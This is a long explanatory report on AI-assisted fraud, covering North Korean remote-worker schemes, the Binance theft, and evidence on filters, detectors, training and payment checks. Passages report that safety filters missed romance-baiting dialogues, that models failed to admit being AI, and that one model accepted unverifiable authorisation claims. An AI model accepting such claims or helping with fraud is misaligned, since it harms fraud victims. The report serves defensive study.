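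But a worker who can't program can also pay somebody who can. The FBI says North Koreans increasingly pass their assignments to freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or neighbouring countries, for a fraction of the salary. If language models could do everything these jobs require, the workers would have less reason to share their pay. They may still want freelancers, because one person can attend only so many meetings even if AI writes all the code.

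Anthropic thinks each worker can now "likely" hold several jobs at once, which would greatly increase the scheme's income. It doesn't say how many jobs each worker held before or after starting to use AI.

### What the schemes earned

On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department (2026) announced two arrests, the seizure of about 187 computers and other devices, and charges against 14 people. Investigators had also searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas. A laptop farm is a place, often a home, where a helper keeps employers' laptops connected to the internet so that workers abroad can control them remotely and appear to be in the United States.

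The two people arrested were Michael James Bostelle of Pennsylvania and Juan Cecilio Pena Carrillo of Texas. Prosecutors allege that between 2019 and 2026 they hosted laptops and helped workers obtain and use false identity documents. According to Greig, the alleged scheme earned North Koreans more than $3 million from about 70 companies in 17 states, including healthcare and cybersecurity firms. The department did not answer when asked whether this case was connected to the Texas searches.

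That works out at about $43,000 per company, enough for about 17 weeks of full-time work at the $62 an hour that Heiding and colleagues assumed for an engineer. Some workers may have earned less or worked part-time, and a few long jobs could have raised the average even if many were short. Still, the average suggests that many of these jobs ended within a year.

If AI helped workers keep their jobs, the jobs should have lasted longer after 2022. The published total combines all seven years, so it can't show whether they did. Greig's account of the indictment does not mention AI, and the $3 million is best read as a measure of the scheme, whether or not the workers used language models.

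*DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) describes the $3 million as money sent back to Pyongyang. The regime probably received less, because the workers had to pay their helpers. Even the full $3 million would be a tiny part of the hundreds of millions of dollars that such schemes bring in each year, according to FBI assessments cited by Anthropic.

Two weeks later the US Treasury imposed sanctions on people it accuses of moving the wages. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that two Russians each allegedly laundered about $3.5 million in cryptocurrency for a North Korean shell company. The Treasury also named the head of a group of workers in Russia, who was responsible for monitoring them and making sure they met earnings targets. Such targets give workers a reason to use Claude, whatever their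 own ability.

### When the victim gets real work

A North Korean programmer who gets a remote job lies to his employer about who he is, where he lives and where his wages go, but he does deliver code. The lies don't show in the code, so a manager who is happy with the work has little reason to investigate. A false invoice is easier to notice because the company gets nothing for its money and the real supplier eventually asks to be paid.

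North Korean remote workers' messages don't need to be as persuasive as a scammer's. A scammer must eventually persuade the victim to do something unusual, such as moving savings to an unknown trading platform. The workers are paid every month without asking and only have to avoid suspicion. Polite, slightly dull messages are enough, and language models write them well. Honest colleagues also use AI for their emails, so a message that sounds like AI is weak evidence of fraud.

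This also means the experiments on changing people's opinions reveal little about the scheme. The worker's reliability matters more, and an employer can judge that from finished work.

The employer's loss is harder to measure when the workers do real work. The $3 million in wages paid for that work, so it is not comparable with the $129 million that prosecutors say the fake executives stole. Much of the harm is to others. The money helps a sanctioned government pay for weapons, and some of the people whose names the workers use are victims of identity theft.

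The employer has also given an unknown person access to its systems. The FBI says some workers, once caught, have threatened to leak company data unless they received large payments. Others have hired people in the United States to threaten companies in person. The employer could therefore lose far more than it paid in wages.

### Why hiring checks miss the workers

Employers usually vet a new recruit in separate steps, such as an ID check, an interview and a background check. The scheme can use a different person for each step, so each check can give an accurate result about somebody who will never do the job. According to the FBI, North Koreans pay Americans to attend interviews, verify false identities, and provide fingerprints or take drug tests.

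*Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme* (Kapko, 2026) describes a 62-year-old American who let others use his identity and top secret security clearance to apply for almost 100 jobs in 2025. An employer who looked him up would have found a real person with a real clearance, but he was not the person applying. The false lawyers in the fake-executive case exploited the same weakness.

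Even so, the applications had limited success. A language model can make it much easier to send 100 applications, but an employer still has to choose the candidate. A genuine clearance, which no model can supply, was evidently not enough either.

Coding tests have become weaker evidence too. If Claude can help a candidate during the test, a good result no longer shows that the candidate can program. In September 2026 Anthropic made a similar point about hacking, saying that investigators can no longer judge who is behind an attack by how sophisticated it is.

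A better check would confirm that the same person completes each step. The employer could ask whoever passed the identity check to collect the laptop in person, and later to explain some recent work on an unannounced video call. A paid stand-in could collect the laptop, but would find it much harder to explain work that somebody else was doing. A worker who appears on camera himself could still get help from a language model during the call, so the check works best against stand-ins.

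### The fake employer in the Binance theft

North Korean hackers also pose as employers. Anthropic describes a campaign called "Contagious Interview", in which they approach software developers with fake job offers and coding tests that contain malware. In October 2024, someone in the campaign opened four Claude accounts. Anthropic's automated checks banned two immediately, and the user abandoned the others without typing anything. Anthropic suspects the group wanted help with its job offers and tests, but the case provides no evidence that AI wrote any of them.

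A fake job offer also played a part in the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. The FBI blamed North Korea and linked the theft to a hacking campaign it calls TraderTraitor (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). North Korea denied involvement and called the accusation "a trite provocation" (ABC News, *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack, criticizes FBI probe*, 2026).

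*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's account of the five months before the theft. In June, an engineer who worked on the exchange's digital wallets downloaded a developer tool that contained malware. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned what his job was and who his colleagues were.

In September, a supposed project director at a nonexistent company used a recruitment platform to contact another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, including a video call with the company's supposed chief executive, the engineer received a coding test containing malware.

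On 20 October the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they began emptying the wallets with stolen credentials. By 3 November, Binance and other companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, which left the thieves with roughly $3.5 billion.

The job offer worked without much pressure because the engineer wanted a new job and programmers expect to download and run code in an interview. The secret takeover in the fake-executive case also made a dangerous request look like a normal part of the process.

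In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, argues that the only new thing about AI's role in the hack was that the victim had it. The attackers otherwise relied on familiar methods such as a fake recruiter, a malicious file and reused credentials, and Segal says that "none of it required a model".

He is probably right that people could have done all of this without a language model, but the attackers may still have used one to write or translate messages. None of these accounts reports that they did, or that the chief executive on the video call was a deepfake. The company was invented, so an ordinary person could have played him without having to resemble anyone.

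It is also unclear from the accounts exactly what the internal AI tool did. It helped the attackers reach more computers, but there is no sign that it persuaded anybody. Its role raises concerns about how much access companies give their own AI tools, which is a different problem from AI-written deception.

Binance says it stopped 57 other attempts by North Korean groups in 2026, some of which also involved fake job interviews (Greig, 2026, *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*). Language models could make such attempts cheaper, but the saving matters little when one success is worth so much, as in the fake-executive case.

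Segal doubts that engineers can learn to recognise a fake interview, and says that anyone who offers a reliable sign "is guessing". His company sells software that looks for suspicious activity on Zoom calls, so this view hardly serves its interests. He recommends running unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine (a temporary computer simulated in software and kept separate from the real one), which protects engineers even when they suspect nothing.

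He also points out that an employee who becomes suspicious after such an interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to looking for another job. He has no evidence that this happened at Binance. He suggests that companies could reduce the risk by promising in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake.

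## Safety filters and scam detectors

If engineers and accounts clerks cannot reliably recognise these frauds, software might do it for them. An AI company can look for signs of fraud in what people ask its models to write, and an email provider, phone maker or employer can do the same with what reaches the victim.

### Why filters missed the romance-baiting dialogues

AI companies offer developers content filters, programs that label harmful messages. Gressel and colleagues tested three: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation API. Ethical rules prevented the team from sending real victims' chats to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting dialogues covering the Hook and the Line. Each dialogue ran for seven simulated days, with 30 to 50 messages a day. Three experts on these scams checked a random 40% of the dialogues.

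For comparison, GPT-4.1 also wrote 250 tax scams, 250 ordinary chats and 250 online shopping scams in which the criminal pretends to have overpaid and demands the difference back. The researchers counted a dialogue as flagged if the filter flagged any message in it.

| Type of dialogue | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Overpayment scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
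| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The researchers nevertheless report a detection rate of 0.0% for romance-baiting, because every flag was a mistake. OpenAI's tool, for example, labelled an affectionate joke about the other person's awkwardness as harassment. Because such mistakes add up over a long conversation, a filter that wrongly flags about one message in 1,300 would flag 18.8% of dialogues this long.

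Llama Guard's results show that a filter can catch fraud when the messages contain threats or demands for money. The other two tools look mainly for abusive language, so they missed the tax and overpayment scams as well. Romance-baiting messages contain very little that any of the three can detect, because a friend could just as easily send "Did you sleep well?" The intent shows only across the whole exchange, when a stranger becomes close unusually fast, lets slip that he is rich and some weeks later mentions an investment.

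The dialogues stopped before anyone asked for money, which made the test harder for the filters. But an AI company may not see those requests either, since senior staff in the compounds take over at the Sinker stage and may not use a language model. Newer filters may do better than these three, though any filter that reads one message at a time will have the same weakness. Commercial models are also expected to admit to being AI when asked, but this second safeguard failed in the team's tests too.

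Gressel and colleagues recommend software that follows the whole conversation and looks for patterns such as sudden intimacy followed by talk of investments. This is sensible, but the software could also flag honest couples, who also grow close quickly and discuss money. It would also need access to the conversation, but scammers move victims to encrypted apps early on. If a scam worker uses ChatGPT only to polish some replies, OpenAI sees only fragments of the exchange.

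### What AI companies do instead

Developers train commercial models to refuse plainly criminal requests, but much of the work behind a fraud doesn't look criminal. The models that Heiding and colleagues used never refused to research a target, and a scam worker who asks a model to translate a friendly message into Portuguese is asking for something many honest people also want.

Developers report how well a new model's refusals work in its system card, a document about the model's tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on difficult conversations modelled on real use. In some of those about self-harm and violence, no single message revealed the user's intent. OpenAI also tested a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Romance-baiting calls for the same approach, but OpenAI describes these particular tests only for self-harm and violence.

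OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra acts more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when it is working as an AI agent and a user asks it to commit fraud. The comparison does not show how many fraudulent requests still succeed.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports mixed results. The model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, although the safety instructions on Anthropic's website reduced the problem. It was also somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. This matters for fraud because a criminal can claim to be running a company's phishing exercise. The summary of results combines every area of Anthropic's usage policy, so it does not show whether requests for help with fraud became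 more likely to succeed.

Both companies have since released newer models. Even a model that refused every openly fraudulent request would still answer those that look innocent, so companies also monitor how people use their accounts. OpenAI uses automated classifiers, human reviewers and investigations. An investigator who finds one group of users translating love letters, designing a fake trading screen and recording workers' debts, as in the Poipet network, can recognise a scam that would not be clear from any single request.

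AI companies usually respond to scammers by banning their accounts. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that the accounts OpenAI banned in February included some whose users posed as law firms and US officials. Bans may seriously disrupt scam compounds that depend on ChatGPT, but a group can switch to another company's model or run an open one itself.

Companies therefore also share indicators, such as the web domains and phone numbers a group uses. Sharing these can disrupt the group more than a ban does. If OpenAI tells a messaging company which phone numbers appear in a scammer's drafts, that company can close accounts on its own service, which OpenAI cannot do. Messaging companies also share information with OpenAI. WhatsApp, for example, gave OpenAI its first lead on the Poipet network.

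According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals use it to run them. But the estimate can include only the criminal use that OpenAI recognises. It also counts uses rather than losses, so a dozen checks of obvious scams count for more than one well-translated conversation that costs someone their savings.

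### Does OpenAI still track persuasion as a risk?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests new models for dangerous abilities before release. In the first version, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself.

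Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI prioritises a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI did not say in its announcement which of these criteria persuasion fails to meet. Fraud would probably not count as "net new", since criminals ran the same scams before language models, and it might not count as "instantaneous or irremediable", since the losses build up over many separate thefts.

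OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to have stopped treating persuasion as a core risk and might now see it as a matter for society and regulators.

In May 2026, OpenAI partly brought persuasion back under the name "harmful manipulation". This is one of four systemic risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and has set capability levels only for the other three. It argues that monitoring after release works better for this risk than testing beforehand. OpenAI also says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

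Even the new category fits fraud poorly. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The framework's definition of systemic risk includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The fake-executive group's alleged thefts total about an eighth of the $1 billion threshold. Cryptocurrency investment fraud costs far more in total, but through thousands of separate thefts.

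OpenAI's preference for monitoring is reasonable for fraud, because a laboratory test of persuasion would not reveal whether a user is a charity fundraiser or a scammer. But monitoring starts after release, when some people may already have lost money, and it does not cover open models running on a criminal's own computer.

Other developers do test for manipulation before release. Google DeepMind (2025) added a capability level for models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations during a conversation. Google DeepMind (2026) describes that level as exploratory and says it used its manipulation studies to test Gemini 3 Pro. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* still includes the level. Google DeepMind's definition is closer to romance-baiting than OpenAI's, because it concerns a conversation with one person rather than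 a campaign aimed at the public.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes an assessment of harmful manipulation. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an influence campaign, and its score fell in the range the company associates with its second tier of manipulation risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

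### Language models that recognise phishing

Software at the recipient's end can examine a message regardless of which model wrote it. Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o the sender's address, subject and text of 381 emails and asked how likely each email was to be suspicious. They counted a score above 50% as an alarm.

| Emails | Number | Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised an alarm | GPT-4o raised an alarm |
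|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written, sent in the click-rate trial | 51 | 100% | 15% |
| Written by human experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |
| Everyday phishing from online databases | 53 | 81% | 69% |
| Legitimate | 18 | 0% | 11% |

The other 250 were AI-written emails to invented people, and Claude caught all of them. It caught 97.25% of the phishing overall, and all ten emails it missed were everyday phishing. These misses are odd because everyday phishing is usually the easiest for people to spot, and some of these emails may have been in Claude's training data. GPT-4o caught only about a quarter of all the phishing.

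The scores partly explain the difference. Claude's scores averaged 76 to 84 for the different kinds of phishing and 15 for legitimate emails, so a threshold of 50 separated them well. GPT-4o's scores averaged 32 for the AI-written emails from the trial and 22 for legitimate ones. A lower threshold would have caught more phishing but also flagged more legitimate emails.

In an earlier test, five models given 20 emails each did much better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its purpose was. For some models, such as Mistral's, asking about suspicion also produced many false alarms.

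The lack of false alarms is the weakest part of Claude's result. The test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 18%. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the collection to measure detection and that it cannot show how a model would handle ordinary email. The tests also began in the third quarter of 2024, and current models are much more capable.

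Claude often gave the sender's address as its reason for suspicion. The address was a good clue in the trial because the emails came from domains the researchers had set up, but it wouldn't help if the message came from a supplier's hacked mailbox. The 97.25% figure is therefore more relevant to phishing for passwords than to the most careful kind of business email compromise.

Even so, language models look like a useful addition to existing filters. When Czybik and colleagues tested the university spam filter in Braunschweig, it caught almost nothing, so even a detector far worse than Claude would catch more.

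### Warnings during a phone call

A phone call leaves less time, because a warning must arrive before the victim reads out a password or agrees to a transfer. Software on some Google Pixel phones already checks calls for signs of a scam and warns the user during the call. Two research projects published in 2026 show how hard it is to make such warnings both accurate and early.

*SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses 571 Korean calls in which criminals posed as prosecutors. The Korean police had released the recordings. The researchers divided the calls into 11,356 extracts and added the same number from scenarios in which a real police officer summons somebody. They then trained small models to detect the scam, predict the caller's next line and explain its purpose.

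| Model | Accuracy | Honest extracts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Korean model with 10.8 billion parameters, after training | 98% | about 2% |
| The same model before training | 71% | about 42% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | about 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70% | about 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67% | about 66% |

The last column shows false positives as a share of honest extracts. Its figures are twice those Kim and colleagues report, because they give false positives as a share of all extracts, and only half were honest. The three commercial models missed almost no scams, but they did so by treating most or many genuine police calls as fraud. A real summons sounds alarming, so this was a hard test. Training on the scammers' usual script almost solved the problem for this one scam. The test provides little evidence about how well the detectors would handle calls from a bank or a courier, or a criminal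 who abandons the script.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether warnings change what people think. They played a scripted prosecutor scam to 98 people who knew the caller might be genuine or a fraud. One group got no warning, another got a single warning when the caller asked for financial information, and a third saw a prediction of the caller's next move at every stage.

When the caller asked for financial information, average suspicion was 5.23 without a warning, 6.00 with one warning and 6.27 with predictions. At the last stage it was 4.43, 5.63 and 5.73. The researchers conclude that their predictions work best, but with groups of about 30 people, the differences between the two kinds of warning are far too small to show this. The results better support the finding that a warning is better than none. Without one, people grew less suspicious towards the end of the call, when the caller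 was summoning them for questioning.

A suspicious person may also stay on the call, and the participants had no money at risk. The researchers point out that a scammer can explain away a phone's warning that a prosecutor is fake, for example by producing forged court documents.

In *Vishing-Tactics-Bench*, Lee, Sul and colleagues (2026) trained software to predict whether a request for information or money was coming in a scam call. The two call for different responses, since a bank could block a transfer but not the disclosure of a password. The data were 5,645 Chinese scam calls written by a language model. Two other models had labelled each of the scammer's lines by its tactic, such as building trust or applying pressure. About 86% of the calls reached a request for information, but only 6.4% reached a demand for money.

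The team set each system's threshold so that it raised a false alarm in at most 10% of the calls that never reached the harm in question. They then counted how often each system gave a warning at least one scammer turn before the demand for money.

- Where the scammer asked for information first, the best trained text-reading system warned early in 75% of 40 calls. Without the tactic labels it managed 70%, a difference of two calls.
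- Where the scammer went straight to the money, a specially trained version of GPT-4.1 mini warned early in 93% of 27 calls. The same model managed only 18% when a request for information came first.

No single system therefore did best on both kinds of call, and the groups are small. One turn's notice may also be only a few seconds. More importantly, all 5,645 calls were fraudulent, so the 10% limit doesn't measure how often the software would interrupt an honest call. Lee and colleagues intend the software to run after another detector has identified the call as a scam.

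Listening to calls raises privacy concerns, so the researchers suggest that the phone could label the tactics itself and send only those labels to an outside service. This would make the software much less accurate. Given one call that led to a demand for money and one that did not, it ranked the first as riskier 92% of the time when it had the words of the calls, compared with 68% when it had only the labels and 50% for random guessing.

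### Deepfake detectors outside the laboratory

Other software tries to detect synthetic voices and faces instead of fraudulent requests. Developers train it on real and fake recordings to pick up traces that people miss, such as unnatural detail in the sound or flickering around the edge of a face. These traces differ from one generator to another, so a detector that does very well on familiar generators can do badly on new ones.

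*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of separating real from fake, openly available video detectors scored 50% lower than they had on older laboratory collections, and audio detectors scored 48% lower. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

A live call is harder to check in some ways than a file from social media. Telephone networks discard part of the sound, and video software compresses the picture whenever the connection is poor. Both can remove the traces a detector needs or add new faults. The detector also has to decide in seconds, while an analyst examining a file can take hours.

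Even an accurate detector may not show the employee whether a call is fraudulent. The false lawyer in the fake-executive case was allegedly a real person speaking, so a detector could correctly have reported a human voice. Many honest companies also now use synthetic voices for routine calls. Detection is most useful against a voice clone of someone the employee knows, such as the chief executive, because the real person has little reason to call in a synthetic voice.

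### Why most alarms would be false

Fraud is so rare that judging every call by ear is impractical, and its rarity is also a problem for a detector that is right 99% of the time. Suppose a company receives a million messages and one in 10,000 is fraudulent. If its detector catches 99% of the fraudulent messages and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, it will flag 99 fraudulent messages and 9,999 honest ones.

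| | Fraudulent | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Messages received | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 |

The detector raises 10,098 alarms and 99 of them are correct, which is about one in 100. The general formula is

share of alarms that are correct = *d* × *b* ÷ (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

where *b* is the share of messages that are fraudulent (the base rate), *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of honest messages it wrongly flags.

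Catching every fraudulent message would hardly change the share of alarms that are correct, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise that share to about half. The false-alarm rate therefore matters most, but the studies above measured it least well. Heiding and colleagues used 18 honest emails. To show that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one honest email in 10,000, researchers would need to test it on about 30,000 of them without a mistake.

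False alarms also cost money. Spending a minute on each of the 10,098 alarms would take one person 168 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. After a few days of checking honest emails, that person will probably start dismissing alarms without reading them.

A low base rate also raises the cost of catching each fraudulent email. Heiding and colleagues put screening at $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails and estimate that most models would prevent more losses than they cost to run. If one email in 10,000 is fraudulent, each one caught would cost $30 to $91, excluding staff time. That is poor value against mass phishing, where few emails succeed and the team's assumed loss is $136, but excellent value if one of the 99 emails caught would have diverted a large supplier payment. The detector would be better value for mailboxes that receive more phishing, and prices may have changed since the study.

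A company can make more of the detector's alarms correct by using it where fraud is more common. If one in 100 messages asking to change a supplier's bank details is fraudulent, the same detector's alarms will be right half the time. The company can also limit the harm a false alarm does. A warning above an email takes a second to read, whereas blocking the email could delay an honest supplier's payment. For the same reason, a phone should not cut off a call because of an alarm that is usually wrong.

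### Watermarks and provenance labels

Without a watermark, detectors can only estimate where a recording or text came from. A watermark is a hidden signal that the developer adds when the model generates the material. In text, the software slightly favours some words over others that would fit equally well, and a program designed to detect this pattern can check for it later. In sound and pictures, the software makes changes too small for people to notice. Google, for example, uses a system called SynthID for text, images, audio and video.

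A criminal who runs an open model can leave out the watermark, and laws that require honest companies to label AI content won't change that. Editing and compression can also weaken a watermark's signal, and a two-line payment request is too short to carry a reliable one.

Honest suppliers also use language models, so a watermark in a supplier's message is not evidence of fraud. A watermark is more informative in a romance-baiting scam, where it can show that a photograph the sender claims to be of themselves is AI-generated.

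Provenance labels document where a file came from. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of how it made or changed the file, and other software can check whether anyone has altered that record. The best-known standard is C2PA, which Adobe, Microsoft and other companies developed. Most genuine files still have no label, and many websites and messaging apps remove labels when people upload a picture, so a missing label is little evidence that a file is fake. The labels also can't be used on live phone calls, because there is no file to attach them to.

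A valid label can also be accurate but unhelpful. Romance-baiting scammers often use stolen photographs of real people, and a label would correctly show that a camera took them. A company could sign its invoices in a similar way so that customers can check who issued them. This would expose a criminal who writes from a lookalike address, but a criminal who controls the supplier's computer might be able to put the supplier's genuine signature on a false invoice.

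## Staff training, payment checks and reimbursement rules

Detectors try to identify messages that are fraudulent or written by software. Companies can also train staff to be wary of unexpected requests, and can check every large payment the same way, no matter who seems to have requested it. If both measures fail, the law determines who bears the loss.

### What training added at a hospital group

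In most phishing training, as in the Braunschweig exercise, the employer sends harmless phishing emails and anyone who clicks sees a page explaining the mistake. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a randomised trial of this method at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian healthcare organisation.

The trial covered 19,789 employees, who received simulated phishing emails in eight months between January and October 2023. The organisation divided them at random into five groups of about 3,950. In four groups, people who clicked saw a training page. The pages differed in whether they were interactive and whether they discussed the email the person had just fallen for. In the fifth group, the control, people who clicked saw an ordinary error message.

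The average click rate across the ten emails was 13.8% in the control group and 12.0% in the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points before rounding. With so many employees, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the benefit is very small. If a criminal emails 20 employees who each decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 95% at the control group's rate and 92% at the trained groups' rate.

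The choice of email mattered far more than training did. A fake notice about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about a new vacation policy fooled 30.8%. Training made almost no difference to how many people fell for the vacation email.

More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and employees completed the training in only 24% of visits. Employees who did not click got no training that month, although many clicked later. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

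Employees who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of a later click than others in the interactive groups. Ho and colleagues think the lesson itself may have helped, because completing a static page brought no such benefit. But completing an interactive lesson meant answering every question, while completing a static page took only a click at the bottom, so those who finished the interactive lesson may have been more careful to begin with.

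Everyone at the organisation also had to take a yearly security course. People who had just taken it clicked about as often as people whose last course was more than a year earlier. Because the control group had to take this course too, the trial shows what the extra training added, but not how employees with no training would behave.

### Why another study found a much larger benefit

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies in a European group throughout 2024. It reports that training halved the rate of successful simulated attacks within six months.

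One difference is that employees who clicked a link, downloaded a file or typed in information had to finish a short course before returning to work, whereas those in San Diego could close the training page. This could explain part of the larger benefit, though San Diego's compulsory yearly course had no clear effect.

The comparison itself is probably more important. The training covered all the employees, so Tóth and colleagues compared later results with those from January, before it began. The emails also changed from month to month, and their success rates ranged from 0% to 36%. If the later ones were easier to recognise, the failure rate would have fallen even without training. The six-month point was also close to July and August, when most of the staff were on leave.

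In San Diego, changes like these affected the control group as much as the trained groups, so they don't explain the 1.7-point difference between them. That difference is therefore the better estimate of the effect of ordinary phishing training. Compulsory training may work somewhat better, but showing that would require a study with an untrained group.

Training also seems to do little for people who click repeatedly. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 campaigns sent to 19,341 staff at a large research university between 2016 and 2020. Of those who clicked in one campaign, 20.0% clicked in the next, compared with 9.3% of those who had not. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people, which could include their type of job.

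After allowing for those differences, the researchers estimate that a click and the training page that followed raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked was sent to a page, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the page from that of the click. Pages that appealed to emotion or urged people to report phishing largely removed the increase. Employers might still do better giving frequent clickers stronger technical protection than repeating the same lesson.

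Reminders may matter more than the content of the training. *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, a 2024 study at a company, tested several versions of this training. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, trained employees did no better than those who only received emails warning of consequences if they failed again. The 2024 study also reports that training could make employees overconfident and that rewards did not help.

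None of these exercises resembles a week of friendly messages from a supposed colleague or recruiter. Caputo, Danley and Ratcliff (2024) came closer in *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations*. Over 12 months, they tested training on how people extract confidential information through apparently normal professional conversation, assigning employees to the training at random. They report that it made employees better at recognising and reporting such approaches. This is encouraging for efforts to prevent fraud that develops slowly, but recognising an attempt to obtain information is easier than refusing to make a payment that the chief executive seems to want.

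### Four checks before the money leaves

Mandatory payment checks can prevent a loss even when an employee believes the criminal's story. The common checks take place at different stages of a payment.

| Check | What it interrupts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Callback check | The request, before anyone acts on it | The employee calls a number the criminal supplied |
| Approval by a second person | The payment, after the first employee has agreed to it | The second person relies on the first one's account |
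| Hold on new bank details | The first transfer to a new account | Nobody investigates during the delay |
| Matching the payee's name | A transfer to an account in another name | The name matches, or the criminal explains why it doesn't |

In a callback check, the employee contacts the supposed sender using contact details already on file. The FBI advises businesses to verify requests to change account information through a second channel. IC3's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* gives a stricter rule, which is never to change a payment without verifying it with the intended recipient. For unexpected calls from a supposed bank or company, IC3 (2025) advises people to hang up, verify the correct number and call it themselves rather than trust caller ID.

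This advice works even against a perfect voice clone. A criminal can fake the voice and number on an incoming call, but normally can't answer the real executive's phone.

A callback check depends on where the phone number came from. Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)* warns customers not to use a phone number or email address from the message itself. A patient criminal could get round this by telling the company that a supplier's phone number had changed, then asking it a month later to pay into a new account. Companies should check a new phone number as carefully as a new account number. A callback check also doesn't protect most victims of romance-baiting, because the only number they have for their supposed partner belongs to the criminal.

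Approval by a second person comes after somebody has accepted the fraudster's story. *Payments Security*, on the US Federal Reserve's FedPayments Improvement website, points out that a second review also creates a pause in which staff may notice the fraud. Operations staff stopped the New York bank's transfer this way in the fake-executive case.

The benefit of a second approver depends on whether the two people judge the request separately. If each misses one false request in ten and their mistakes are independent, together they will miss one in 100. They will still miss one in ten if the second person accepts what the first says. The second approver should therefore make a separate callback check, particularly if the first has promised to keep the deal secret.

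The Federal Reserve site also suggests that staff agree on code words in advance. These help when the chief executive really is travelling and hard to reach. But a code word sent by email doesn't protect against a criminal who can read the mailbox.

A company can also hold the first payment to a new account for a few days and notify the supplier through its old contact details. The delay gives the real supplier time to object. This safeguard fails if the notice goes to a mailbox the criminal controls, or if managers routinely make exceptions for urgent payments, since nearly every false request is presented as urgent.

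Banks can impose delays too. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, describes a law that since 30 October 2024 has let British payment firms hold a transfer they suspect is fraudulent for longer than before, up to four business days. The extra time could help most when the victim trusts the criminal, because the bank can contact the police or the receiving bank even if the customer insists that nothing is wrong.

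In a payee name check, the bank compares the name the customer enters with the name on the account. Frontier Economics reports that the British version now covers around 99% of transfers through Faster Payments, the country's main system for near-instant transfers. The check is well suited to catching false invoices, because a criminal can easily put the supplier's name on an invoice but must use a bank account in another name.

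The criminal may explain the difference in names by saying the supplier has a new parent company, or may open an account under a similar business name. A matching name also would not show that a one-off deal, like the supposed takeover in the fake-executive case, was real.

The evidence for these checks is much weaker than the evidence on training and comes mainly from individual cases. British invoice fraud fell as name matching spread, but banks also introduced other defences in those years. A company could test its callback checks by sending staff a harmless request to change a supplier's account and counting how many call the number on file. It would learn more about its risk of business email compromise from that count than from a click rate.

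If every check fails, the company may still recover the money by acting quickly. IC3 has a team that asks banks to freeze stolen funds. In 2025 the team handled 3,574 incidents involving transfers within the United States, and banks froze $507 million of the $833 million lost, or 61%.

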